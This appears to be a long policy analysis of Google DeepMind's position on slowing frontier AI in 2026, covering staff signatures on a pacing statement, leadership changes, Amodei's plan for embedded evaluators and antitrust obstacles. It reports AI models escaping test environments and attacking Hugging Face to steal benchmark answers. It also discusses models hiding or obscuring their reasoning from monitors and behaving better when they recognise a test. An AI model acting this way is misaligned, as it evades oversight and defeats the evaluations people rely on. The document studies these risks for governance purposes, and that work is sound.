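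Soares, who had complained that Hassabis's essay understated the danger, called the statement "decent by the standards of 2024" but too soft. He pointed out that "emerging risks" could refer to today's models breaking out of test environments or to future AIs replacing humanity. The blogger agrees that the wording is deliberately ambiguous and defends it as a way to get more people to sign. That is probably right, but it means we can learn less from a signature about what the signer believes.

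### Who signed from Google

GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list of signatories that day. The copy, also titled *Pacing the Frontier*, lists 1,134 people, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The most senior signatories from Google were Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, and Anca Dragan, who leads its work on AI safety and alignment. Rohin Shah, Neel Nanda, Victoria Krakovna and Tom Everitt, all well-known safety researchers at the lab, also signed.

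The affiliation "Google" covers more than Google DeepMind. One signatory is a security officer at Google Cloud, and many others list no team. The list gives even Dragan's employer as Google, so readers can't tell from it how many of the 191 work at the lab.

Andrew Trask, an AI researcher, divided the number of signatures from each company by its headcount on LinkedIn. By his figures, which thezvi reproduces, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's. But for Google, he seems to have divided signatures from the whole company by the staff of Google DeepMind alone, about 10,200 people, so the lab's true share was probably lower. Anthropic's employees were therefore at least five times as likely to sign as Google DeepMind's. Some of that difference may come from the example of Anthropic's leadership, since Amodei signed the statement and the company endorsed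 it.

Legg was not among the signatories named on the first day, but he was on the list by the morning of 30 July, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*. A later version of *Pacing the Frontier*, with 1,386 signatories, lists him near the top. Hassabis, who was still chief executive in July, and Kavukcuoglu were not named on the first day and are not among the first twenty people shown in the later version. Those twenty include Amodei and several companies' chief scientists, so either man would presumably be among them if he had signed.

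Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the statement. OpenAI said that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. According to Axios, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's language and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials. Neither Stan nor Notebookcheck mentions an endorsement from Google.

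Google may have stayed out because Hassabis had just published his own plan and was lobbying for it. Another guess is that Google's lawyers were nervous about the company calling for coordination with competitors, since a federal judge had ruled in 2024 that it illegally maintained a monopoly in online search.

The lack of Hassabis's signature is weak evidence that he disagreed. He and Legg both signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk in 2023, and in his July essay he went further than *Pacing the Frontier* by naming a kind of institution that could coordinate a slowdown. Altman's name was also missing on the first day, even though his company endorsed the request.

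### What the signatories from Google wanted

Seventy people added public comments on the first day, and more followed. According to the statement's site, the comments are personal and do not necessarily represent any company's views.

Sekhon expects a "coming intelligence explosion" and thinks people can manage its risks only if they build tools to pace "the riskiest capabilities" before they need them. This is narrower than pacing AI as a whole. For example, a lab might hold back a model's hacking skills while still improving its biology or translation. That would be hard in practice, because general-purpose models tend to improve at many things together.

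Stephanie Chan, a research scientist, wrote that after a decade in AI she was still surprised every few months by how fast it advanced. She wrote that many prominent leaders, including Hassabis, had publicly supported the ability to slow down, and she named competition and antitrust law among the obstacles to coordination. Her description of Hassabis is accurate, but supporting the ability to slow down is different from wanting to slow down now. Chan said she had signed to give societies more options.

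Danny Sawyer, who works on frontier AI at Google, thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and could do more harm than good without proper care. He signed because, if somebody was going to attempt it, he would rather they researched and planned it beforehand than improvised during a crisis. The government's sudden restrictions on Anthropic's models in June suggest that his worry about improvisation was realistic.

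Two of the safety researchers explained what they would want the time for. Zachary Kenton leads a team working on amplified oversight, which uses AI to help people judge the work of other AI systems. He thought oversight was a tractable problem but that making it robust would take more research and time. Xerxes Dotiwalla wrote that researchers can test whether an AI behaves well but can't yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters. He argued that the world needs the option of a coordinated slowdown until they can. Developing such a test could also be the condition for ending a slowdown. That condition is more specific than anything Hassabis has suggested, though a convincing test might take many years to develop.

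Swante Scholz, the most direct about Google itself, worried that "my company is contributing to AI race dynamics" that make catastrophe much more likely. Jon Wolverton, a software engineer, thought competition was forcing all the labs to minimise their work on catastrophic risks.

Jeff Klingner, another engineer, argued that coordination becomes possible once people in China, the United States and the labs all know that the others want to slow down too. This is the reasoning of the stag hunt. The list can create some of that shared knowledge among American labs, which supplied nearly all the signatures, but it is little evidence of what Chinese labs intend.

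Under the statement, the government would act first, but labs could begin without it. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said in his comment that he wanted labs to start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily. In a September letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), the state lawmakers who led the writing of three laws on frontier AI similarly called on all the labs to immediately establish a mutually agreed pacing framework.

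### A safety plan that does not depend on a slowdown

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) had set out the safety team's technical position in April 2025. It described how a lab could build AGI without causing harm severe enough to damage humanity as a whole. At least 13 of its 30 authors signed *Pacing the Frontier* on its first day, including one who had moved to Anthropic. Legg, another author, signed soon afterwards. The paper is therefore good evidence of what many of the same people thought a lab should do if nobody slowed down.

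It concentrates on misuse, in which a person deliberately uses an AI to do harm, and misalignment, in which the AI knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. To prevent misuse, a lab would test models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft and restrict who can use the most dangerous ones. To address misalignment, it would first try to train the model to behave well, using better oversight. It would also monitor the model and limit its access to other systems in case the training failed, much as a company might treat an employee it did not trust.

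The team based its plan on assumptions about how AGI will arrive, including that developers could plausibly build powerful AI systems by 2030. Since there might be little time, it wanted "anytime" safeguards, which a lab could put in place quickly if needed. It therefore favoured methods that fit the way labs already train models.

Shah and colleagues acknowledged that other approaches might give stronger theoretical guarantees, but they doubted that these would be ready in time, so they accepted methods that were more ad hoc and had "rough edges". In 2022 Hassabis had imagined pausing near AGI so that researchers could prove things mathematically about their systems. Three years later, his safety team was planning for the possibility that nobody would have time to do that. A long enough pause would make the more rigorous approaches worth trying again.

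The team also assumed continuity, meaning that general abilities would improve without large jumps as developers gradually added computing power and research effort. Each new model would then be similar enough to the last for a lab to test its safeguards and correct mistakes along the way. But the team said it did not rely on any limit to how fast progress could happen in calendar time, because automated research might speed everything up.

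Suppose a lab takes twelve months to achieve a certain gain in capability, and its safety team needs three months to test the new model and fix any problems, which leaves nine months to spare. If AI systems doing the research cut the twelve months to one, the lab will make three more such gains while the team is working on the first model, leaving the team three models behind. Progress is still continuous in the paper's sense, because each step is as small as before.

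The paper's response is that AI may have to take on more of the safety work as well. If AI cut the three months of testing and fixing to two weeks, the team in this example would catch up. The disagreement is over whether safety research can speed up as much as capabilities research. Automating it may be harder, because progress on capabilities can often be measured with a test score, while somebody has to judge whether a safety argument is sound. People also find it harder to supervise a system the further its abilities exceed their own, as the paper itself points out. If safety research speeds up less, a slowdown would be valuable even to a lab that followed the whole plan.

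The plan also covers only systems up to the level of the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and leaves new risks from superintelligence for future work. This is sensible if researchers have years to do that work, but less so if automated research moves a lab past that level in a few months.

The paper's extended abstract says that technical solutions are "only half of the picture", and it does not include pausing among its measures. The other half is governance, particularly agreement on standards that could prevent competition from causing a race to the bottom on safety. The team left out of scope what it called structural risks, which are harms that arise from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems, and that no one of them could have prevented by behaving differently. A race between labs fits that description well, so *Pacing the Frontier*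 takes up a problem that the technical plan had deliberately left to others.

Someone can consistently support both documents. But the people who know the technical plan best also wanted the option of more time, which suggests that many of them do not think the plan is enough by itself.

### What a staff signature shows about Google

The signatures of Google employees are better evidence of what those employees expect than of what Google will do. Google builds frontier models, and some of the signatories have probably seen results that outsiders haven't. They signed a statement that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. According to thezvi, the statement's clearest lesson is that many employees expect this to happen soon and are terrified of the consequences.

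The signatures are weaker evidence of whether these employees would support a slowdown at Google today. Legg later said, in September, that abilities must not get ahead of safety. But according to 凤凰网, Dragan and Shah argued that month that the industry could keep building more capable models if developers designed them so that people could still follow their reasoning.

The signers' seniority matters somewhat, because a chief strategy officer and a co-founder would be unlikely to sign if the company's leadership strongly objected. Their signatures suggest that Google could at least tolerate the request, which was easy because the statement included no requests of Google itself.

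Google has also gone ahead with decisions that its safety researchers opposed. Alex Turner, who co-wrote the 2025 paper, tried and failed to stop the company from making a deal with the Pentagon, and later resigned. The deal let the military use Google's models for almost any purpose, including autonomous weapons, according to *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, a 2026 LessWrong post. Turner writes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that senior managers insisted Google would not give in to the Pentagon, and that the company then quietly signed the deal.

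Staff pressure has worked at Google before. In 2018 about 4,000 employees signed a letter asking Google's own chief executive to cancel Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and the company decided not to renew it. The letter had about twenty times as many signatures from Google as *Pacing the Frontier* had on its first day. In an equivalent letter about pacing, staff might make a similarly specific request, such as asking Google to endorse the statement officially or to publish how much of its AI research is already done by AI systems, and the company would have to agree or refuse.

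## Who at Google could order a slowdown

A staff letter about pacing would need to reach someone with the authority to agree to it. Hassabis appeared to have that authority until 5 August 2026, when he became chair and Kavukcuoglu took over daily management. How much his earlier statements about pausing still matter depends largely on Kavukcuoglu and Pichai, who have said much less on the subject.

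### The change of 5 August

Hassabis told staff he wanted "the time and space to focus on the big picture" and to influence what came next, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). In a public post quoted in AFP's *Google Shakes up AI Division as DeepMind Chief Shifts Role* (2026), he said he would work on long-term strategy and scientific breakthroughs, and do more at Isomorphic Labs, the Alphabet drug discovery company he still runs.

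Google did not appoint another chief executive for the lab. In a post reproduced in ANI's *Alphabet Restructures AI Leadership; Demis Hassabis Takes Top Scientist Role* (2026), Pichai made Kavukcuoglu "responsible for all aspects of model development" and said Hassabis would stay "closely connected" to him and the lab's teams. That gives Hassabis some influence over the person who decides, but not a veto. The lab had not traditionally had a chair separate from its executives, according to Engadget's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping down*, so there is no precedent for what a chair can block.

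The press linked the change to a bad year. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) describes repeated delays to Gemini 3.5 Pro and a run of departures. In one week in June, Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer left for OpenAI and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize with Hassabis for AlphaFold, left for Anthropic. Minutes after Hassabis's news, it became public that chief scientist Jeff Dean was leaving to start a company with several colleagues. Three engineers blamed the model delays on Google's failure to prioritize coding, and one of them had been working 60-hour weeks to catch up. Google had fallen behind, apparently without anyone there choosing to slow down.

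Accounts differ on how much the change mattered. *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* (Albergotti, 2026) cites two people familiar with Hassabis's thinking, who said nobody had forced him out. He got little satisfaction from being a technology executive and had been passing control of Gemini to Kavukcuoglu. Peers, in *What Google’s AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession*, thought the news meant little because Kavukcuoglu already ran the lab day to day. The engineers who spoke to Nolan thought it mattered more, describing power moving from London to Google's headquarters in California and a lab losing some of its independence. A Google spokesperson disputed this and said the lab would keep separate leadership and research autonomy.

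If Albergotti and Peers are right, Hassabis's earlier statements deserve slightly less weight, because he had already given up much of his control over Gemini when he told Chang in January that he would advocate a pause and when he proposed a standards body in July, though he still had the title of chief executive. According to Reuters, Kavukcuoglu had been reporting to both Pichai and Hassabis since becoming chief AI architect in June 2025. In August he stopped reporting to Hassabis.

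### Kavukcuoglu and Pichai on speed

Kavukcuoglu has spent 13 years at the lab and started its deep learning team. In a 2025 memo, Pichai gave him the job of getting models into Google's products with "faster iteration". In his own memo on taking over, quoted by Axios, Kavukcuoglu said that the mission of building AI responsibly had not changed, and that the lab "must operate with absolute intention and velocity". His main focus was to deliver the plans for Gemini "as we progress toward AGI".

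He gave a fuller view in a Financial Times interview published on 29 November. According to *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026), he called being at the frontier "priority zero" and was "100 per cent certain" that Google would define it. *DeepMind主管 AI已助自身改良* (羅, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, adds that reaching AGI first remains Google's long-term goal. In the interview, he also attributed some of Gemini's recent progress to AI's growing role in building its own successors. Faisal warns that social media posts exaggerated this claim and that the interview gave no figure for how much AI had helped.

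Kavukcuoglu did say that Google would never completely give up human oversight of this process, because it was wary of losing control of a superintelligence. About 88% of code changes at the lab still need repeated human guidance or contributions, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Kavukcuoglu also said on a podcast in November that AI agents controlled only part of the computing power used to train the next Gemini. But Google could keep its promise of oversight with a few people approving the plans of thousands of agents, and AI development could still go much faster than it does today.

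Neither the quoted parts of his August memo nor these accounts of the November interview include any view on pausing if rivals did. He may have a view, but a competitor wondering whether Google would join a pause could not learn it from these sources.

Pichai has been asking for speed for years. In April 2024, he described a reorganisation in Google's *Building for our AI future* as part of an effort to "improve velocity and execution". That July, he told investors that the risk of spending too little on AI was dramatically greater than the risk of spending too much.

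In March 2023 the hosts of the New York Times podcast Hard Fork asked Pichai about the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a pause, and suggested that he could simply email his engineers and tell them to take six months off. He wondered what that would achieve if other companies carried on, and said he saw no effective way to do it without governments. Pichai raised this as a difficulty with pausing, whereas Hassabis later told Chang that he would advocate a pause if much the same difficulty went away.

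### The ethics board and the talks over independence

DeepMind's founders once tried to prevent Google from having the final say over AGI. As part of its 2014 purchase of DeepMind, Google agreed to set up an ethics board, but it never published a list of members. In 2019 the Economist's magazine 1843 reported that a confidential agreement would give this board control of AGI if DeepMind built it.

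Under an agreement like that, the board could have barred Google from deploying or selling the finished system as it pleased. The board would have been much less useful for slowing down beforehand, because its main power would begin only once AGI existed. Its members would also have had to agree that AGI existed, and Brockman and Legg could not agree on whether GPT-6 Astra was AGI. The board also achieved little in practice. It was apparently the same safety board whose meeting at SpaceX so angered Hassabis, and Musk helped found a competitor later that year.

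The founders then spent years negotiating for legal independence. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks without granting it. One idea had been to give DeepMind the kind of legal structure that non-profit groups use, on the grounds that a single company should not control such powerful AI. With its own board and legal control of its research, DeepMind could presumably have refused to give Google a model, release it by a certain date or let an army use it. Such a board might have stopped a deal like the one with the Pentagon in 2026.

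Even with formal independence, DeepMind would still have depended on Google for money and chips. In 2019 Alphabet wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it. DeepMind could have refused its owner's demands only as long as the owner kept funding it.

Another weakness of the plan was that if an independent DeepMind had paused, Google Brain could have continued, perhaps with the computing power DeepMind was no longer using. Alphabet ran the two labs separately until they merged in 2023, as Patel of The Verge explains. The merger ended Hassabis's hopes of separation, but it also put Google's frontier models under one management. An order to slow down would now cover much more of Google's work than a refusal by DeepMind would have in 2021, though someone other than Hassabis would have to give it.

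### From the model team to the board

The teams that train Gemini answer to Kavukcuoglu. In April 2025, Google DeepMind described two internal groups that advise on safety. The Responsibility and Safety Council reviews projects against Google's AI principles, and the AGI Safety Council, which Legg leads, studies the risks of AGI and recommends safeguards. Legg has since signed *Pacing the Frontier*, so at least one influential person in this part of the company wants a way to slow down. But a safety review assesses whether a particular model is dangerous, so a lab could pass every review and still double the size of its training runs each year.

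How fast models improve depends heavily on how many chips and researchers the company assigns to them. Kavukcuoglu can reassign both within the lab, and Pichai can do so across Google, where Search and cloud customers also need chips. One engineer told Nolan that Google's usual response to underperformance is a huge reorganisation and "a reallocation of compute and priorities". A slowdown would require a similar reallocation, but away from model development, so Pichai and, on a smaller scale, Kavukcuoglu are best placed to order one.

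Pichai answers to Alphabet's board, which shareholders elect. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held a majority of the votes between them through special shares that carry ten votes each. If they agreed, they could protect a chief executive from investors angry about a slowdown, or replace the directors who had allowed it.

Brin, at least, seems unlikely to ask for a slowdown. He came out of retirement to work on AI, and an engineer described him to Nolan as "incredibly hands-on". In a February 2025 memo that The New York Times obtained, he told staff that the "final race to A.G.I. is afoot" and recommended working 60 hours a week.

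Dean gave another reason to doubt that Google's leadership would order a slowdown. He told the Times that outside a public company he would have more freedom to make decisions that were not purely in the company's financial interest. His new company is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Alphabet's directors have more legal freedom than his remark might suggest, though they probably face stronger pressure from the share price. American courts rarely overrule a board that gives up some profit for a defensible reason, such as avoiding a catastrophe.

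### What Alphabet has at stake

Alphabet plans to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026. In July it reported quarterly revenue of $120 billion, up 24%, with cloud revenue up 82%. If every quarter's revenue matched that, infrastructure would take more than 40% of the year's total. Albergotti notes that this spending pushed free cash flow (the cash left after investment) below zero for the first time since Google went public in 2004. The Gemini app had more than 950 million monthly users by August. But according to Faisal, investors' worries about the spending cut the company's value by about half a trillion dollars on one day in October.

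Sekhon, the lab's chief strategy officer, told a conference on AI agents that recursive self-improvement was a "key part of the investment thesis" behind the industry's spending, Efrati reports in *Google DeepMind Exec Says Unprecedented Capex Is Actually a Bet On ‘RSI’*. Sekhon also conceded that today's revenue could not justify the spending, according to The Next Web's *A DeepMind exec finally said what the trillion-dollar AI spend is for*.

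Sekhon also signed *Pacing the Frontier*. He can consistently expect self-improving AI to pay for the data centres and want a way to slow it down. But if he is right about the investments, Alphabet's investors are counting on the same kind of AI development that the signatories most want to be able to pace.

A short pause might cost Google less than these figures suggest. If it covered only the training of more capable models, Google could use the idle chips to serve customers, and Albergotti thinks a shortage of data centres is one thing holding back the use of AI. A pause of a few months could even improve the company's cash flow. A long one would be far more expensive, because Google has been building for demand it expects better models to create.

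Google could also lose revenue if every lab paused, because some of its best cloud customers are rivals that might need fewer chips. In October 2025 Anthropic announced that it would use up to a million of Google's AI chips, in a deal worth tens of billions of dollars. Such contracts could help verify a pause, because a supplier knows roughly how much computing power its customers are using, though Anthropic probably wouldn't want a competitor to inspect it.

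### Less power, or more freedom to argue

The August change looks like bad news for anyone hoping that Google will slow down. Hassabis, the executive who had talked most about pausing, no longer has the final say within the lab on when a Gemini model is ready, and one Google executive told Albergotti that the feeling inside the company was that development would speed up. The change also weakens Hassabis as a negotiator, because he would have to take any bargain back to Pichai, while Amodei and Altman still run their companies and can offer to change what those companies do.

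But a chief executive who calls for a slower pace also has to defend his own product launches, as Hassabis found at Davos. As chair, he has fewer launches to defend and more time for governments and rival labs. His own explanation for the change fits this reading, as does Albergotti's observation that preventing AI from accidentally causing catastrophe is one of the things Hassabis cares about most.

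Hassabis has probably gained only a little freedom. He had already spoken freely about slowing down while he was chief executive, and as an officer of Alphabet he would still find it hard to campaign openly against Pichai's plans. He may also have lost only a little power, given how much of Gemini he had already handed over. The clearest change is that competitors have less reason to rely on an offer from him to slow down. In January he could at least speak for a lab that he ran, but competitors would now have more reason to rely on the same offer if Pichai made it.

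## The September 2026 call for a slowdown and Google DeepMind's response

On 12 September 2026, five weeks after Hassabis handed over the running of Google DeepMind, Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked the whole industry to slow down. In January he had told the Davos audience that the labs couldn't do this. Now he presented a plan and committed Anthropic to its first step without waiting for anyone else. Altman, Musk and Hassabis all backed him within about a day. Hassabis had always said that others would have to slow down too, and this is the closest they have come to agreeing.

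### What Amodei proposed

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing course. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because models were doing more of the work of building their successors. The second was his alarm at OpenAI's escaped models, which had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity benchmark. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face contained the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable group of AI agents with similar faults could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers.

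He therefore wanted companies to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". They would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had.

His plan has three steps, which he thought need not happen strictly in order. First, each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to check its safety practices, report incidents and examine both how it trains models and the finished products. Anthropic promised to do this unilaterally, and Amodei asked governments to make other companies match it. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress", with help from their governments. Third, the democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance.

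Amodei thought the 2023 call for a pause made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argued that today's models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. Hassabis had the same intuition in 2022, when he told Fry that the time to stop and analyse the systems would be close to AGI.

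Gaining a year or two would take a substantial slowdown. A lab that would reach the critical level in two years at full speed would have to work at two-thirds of that speed to gain one year and at half speed to gain two. At Davos, Hassabis had asked for "a bit of a slightly slower pace".

### Who agreed, and to what

In the days before the call, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, quit the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. OpenAI had also published a policy statement in which its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the company would support international ways of deciding "when and how development should slow or stop".

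Altman agreed with Amodei and pledged to give evaluators the same access at OpenAI. In remarks quoted in ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), he said that progress would still be rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", and that this would be well worth it. Musk, who runs xAI, also voiced support. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, opposed a coordinated slowdown.

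Hassabis wrote on X that the "direction is correct" but that the details needed refining, according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). In one respect, this was a stronger statement than the one he made to Chang in January, because he was responding to a plan that a competitor had already begun to carry out. But by then he was the lab's chair and could no longer promise that Gemini's developers would follow it.

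Hassabis was also endorsing something different from the pause Chang had asked him about, since Amodei's plan explicitly isn't a pause. In November, Amodei went further and called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). So the universal pause Hassabis said he would advocate had lost one of its most important potential participants, while a slowdown among American labs had become much more likely.

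A few days after Amodei's essay, Legg told the Financial Times that AI's capabilities must not outrun safety controls, and he called Amodei's proposal "interesting directionally" and "worth considering", according to Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*. That is milder than one might expect from someone who had signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July. Constantin describes the proposal as a call to slow the release of frontier models, but Amodei's essay asks labs to slow the improvement of the models themselves. Legg's answer is therefore weaker evidence of his view of the full plan than the headlines suggested.

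The leaders of four American frontier labs had now said something favourable about slowing down, if Hassabis still counts as one of Google's leaders. That would have met the July version of his condition fairly well, because his essay referred to a slowdown among frontier labs. It fell far short of the version he gave Chang, which required the whole world to slow down. Even among American companies, Zuckerberg's opposition was a problem, since one lab that keeps racing can make the others' restraint look foolish.

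### More capable models that people can still read

The DeepMind Institute opened the same week. Legg, Hassabis and Manyika wrote in their launch essay that they expected the remaining gaps between AI and human abilities to close soon, and they listed a loss of control over self-improving systems among their concerns. Constantin notes that the institute's pieces carry a warning that they "should not be read as Google's official view".

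In their essay for the institute, Shah and Dragan argue for designing capable models so that people can still follow their reasoning. This could reduce the danger without necessarily slowing development. Many current models work through a hard problem in writing before they answer. A person or a second AI system can read this text and may notice that the model is planning to cheat on a test or get around a restriction. This monitoring doesn't require understanding the billions of numbers inside the model.

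Readable reasoning could easily disappear. Developers could build models that pass information between steps as strings of numbers, which hold more information than words but which people can't read. Training can also push models towards private shorthand, or teach them to leave out thoughts that would be penalised. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by some forty researchers from several labs and institutes, including Shah, Dragan and Legg, called readable reasoning a "fragile" opportunity for this reason.

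Their idea, like a slowdown, might require the labs to agree on limits. If reasoning in numbers worked better than reasoning in words, a lab that stuck to words would fall behind one that didn't. Every lab would then want its rivals to accept the same restriction, so the industry would need an agreement on design instead of speed. This agreement would probably be easier to check, because an inspector can look at how a model passes information from one step to the next. It would also burden the labs less than a general slowdown.

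But readable reasoning mostly helps people catch a misbehaving model. It doesn't give society more time to adapt, which was Hassabis's main reason at Davos for wanting a slower pace. And if AI agents produce millions of pages of reasoning a day while they build the next model, people will have to rely on other AI systems to read nearly all of it.

### What the companies then committed to

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving the access Amodei had promised to METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. Six METR employees received equipment and workspace at Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as other evaluators.

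OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of assessors but concluded that the arrangement did not provide the employee-like access Altman had promised. He also noted that OpenAI justified the agreements by citing the White House accord of 29 September and did not mention Altman's pledge. The accord calls for less than the pledge, so a company could comply with it while doing less than its chief executive announced.

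Google's clearest commitment as a company was to that same accord. Pichai signed it, called the moment "historic and consequential" and said the president had asked the industry "to step up", according to IANS's *Pichai backs White House AI safety accord* (2026). He compared the new processes to the financial controls large corporations already use. The comparison shows the limits of what he signed, because a financial auditor checks that a company's accounts are accurate and its controls work but doesn't tell the company to grow more slowly.

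Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that the signatories already followed several of the practices the accord recommends. Google could hire an auditor to review selected documents once a year and still honour the accord. Anthropic gave outsiders a desk, a laptop and the freedom to look around, but the accord would not require Google to do the same.

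Hassabis and Legg had endorsed a direction, and Pichai had committed Google to having someone check its controls. Neither is a promise by Google to improve its models more slowly.

### What evaluators can check

Amodei presents embedded evaluators as the key to verifying any later agreement on pace. They would see more than outsiders usually do. Until recently, evaluators often tested only a model's final version, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the problem behind the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test, and its safety depends partly on things outside the model, such as whether the company monitors all of its AI agents. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants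 to be an embedded evaluator itself, but the OpenAI incident supports it.

The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, made more specific recommendations in September. Its *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* advises evaluators to start with how a company monitors its internal agents, what it allows those agents to do, and whether its models are aligned (reliably pursue what their developers intend). It says evaluators should work continuously and publish detailed reports at least every quarter.

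To check a slowdown as well, the evaluators would need to know how much computing power went into training and research, how many experiments AI agents were running and how quickly the lab's best internal model was improving. Anthropic gives "compute or training information" as an example of commercially sensitive material it cannot publish, but a rival would want that information when deciding whether to slow down.

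Evaluators could get around this by publishing a conclusion without the figures behind it. For instance, METR might confirm that Anthropic had used no more than the agreed amount of computing power for training in the last three months. Google would learn whether Anthropic had kept the deal, but nothing useful about its methods. However, EconoTimes reports that Anthropic kept the authority to require redactions of some sensitive findings, so an agreement on pace would need a short list of statements that no company could remove from the report.

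The measurements would also need a baseline. Altman wants AI to advance more slowly "than it otherwise could", but nobody can observe how fast it otherwise would have advanced. If automated research doubled a lab's rate of progress and the lab then cut that rate by a quarter, it could honestly report that it had slowed down, although its models would be improving 50% faster than before the automation. A fixed limit, such as a maximum gain on an agreed set of tests every three months, would be easier to check than a promise to go slower than planned.

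OpenAI has taken a step towards a public record of this kind by releasing data on how its models' perplexity has changed over time, which Mowshowitz welcomed. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For a text of *N* words (or pieces of words), it is

exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ),

where *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the *i*th word before seeing it. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as unsure, on average, as if it were choosing between ten equally likely words, so lower is better. A steeper fall would suggest faster progress, provided OpenAI used the same text each time. But perplexity doesn't capture everything a model learns in later training, including how to use tools and carry out long tasks, which matter a great deal for both automated research and hacking.

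Google is harder to check from outside than a lab that rents its computing power, because it designs its own chips and runs its own data centres. If Google gave METR the same access that Anthropic has given it, METR would work inside three of the leading labs and could compare their pace without passing secrets between them.

Even perfect inspection would not settle what happens to a lab that breaks the agreement. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that banks listen to their supervisors because a government can impose serious penalties. METR can publish a critical report, but it can't fine anyone. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) similarly warns that the evaluations "may not amount to much" if companies ignore the findings when making decisions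 about frontier development.

### Agreements between competitors

Amodei acknowledged that some of the most useful coordination would be "legally challenging" and would need the government's support. American law bars competitors from agreeing to restrain trade unreasonably, and courts are especially strict about agreements to limit output. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic privately agreed to train weaker models than they could, customers might argue that the companies had conspired to sell a worse product.

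Good intentions might not protect the labs from antitrust law. In the 1970s an association of American engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument in 1978, because competitors can't excuse such an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful. The Justice Department had also sued the big American carmakers in 1969, accusing them of using a cooperation agreement to delay equipment that would reduce pollution. They settled without a trial. The labs' motives would be much better than those the government attributed to the carmakers, but outsiders may not be able to tell whether an agreement to hold back a product protects the public or the companies.

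Google has more reason than its rivals to be nervous about this because of the 2024 ruling on its search monopoly. Even if a friendly administration promised not to sue, state governments and private customers still could, and private plaintiffs can win three times their losses.

Congress could solve the problem with a narrow exemption. The Defense Production Act may offer a quicker way. It lets the government approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defence and gives participants a defence against competition lawsuits. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. It is uncertain whether an AI slowdown would qualify, and the administration would have to want one.

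The law is a fair reason for Google to avoid a private deal on how fast to train models, but a poor reason not to take the other steps. Google can host evaluators or slow down without making an agreement with anyone. American courts also give companies broad protection when they jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would restrict competition, so Google could openly lobby with Anthropic and OpenAI for a legal limit on the pace of development.

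### The administration in Washington

President Trump dismissed the September warnings as exaggerated and blamed them on "very negative forces", according to The Times of Israel. At the end of the month, Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President Vance preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. Basu (2026) summarized the terms of the industry accord in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*."

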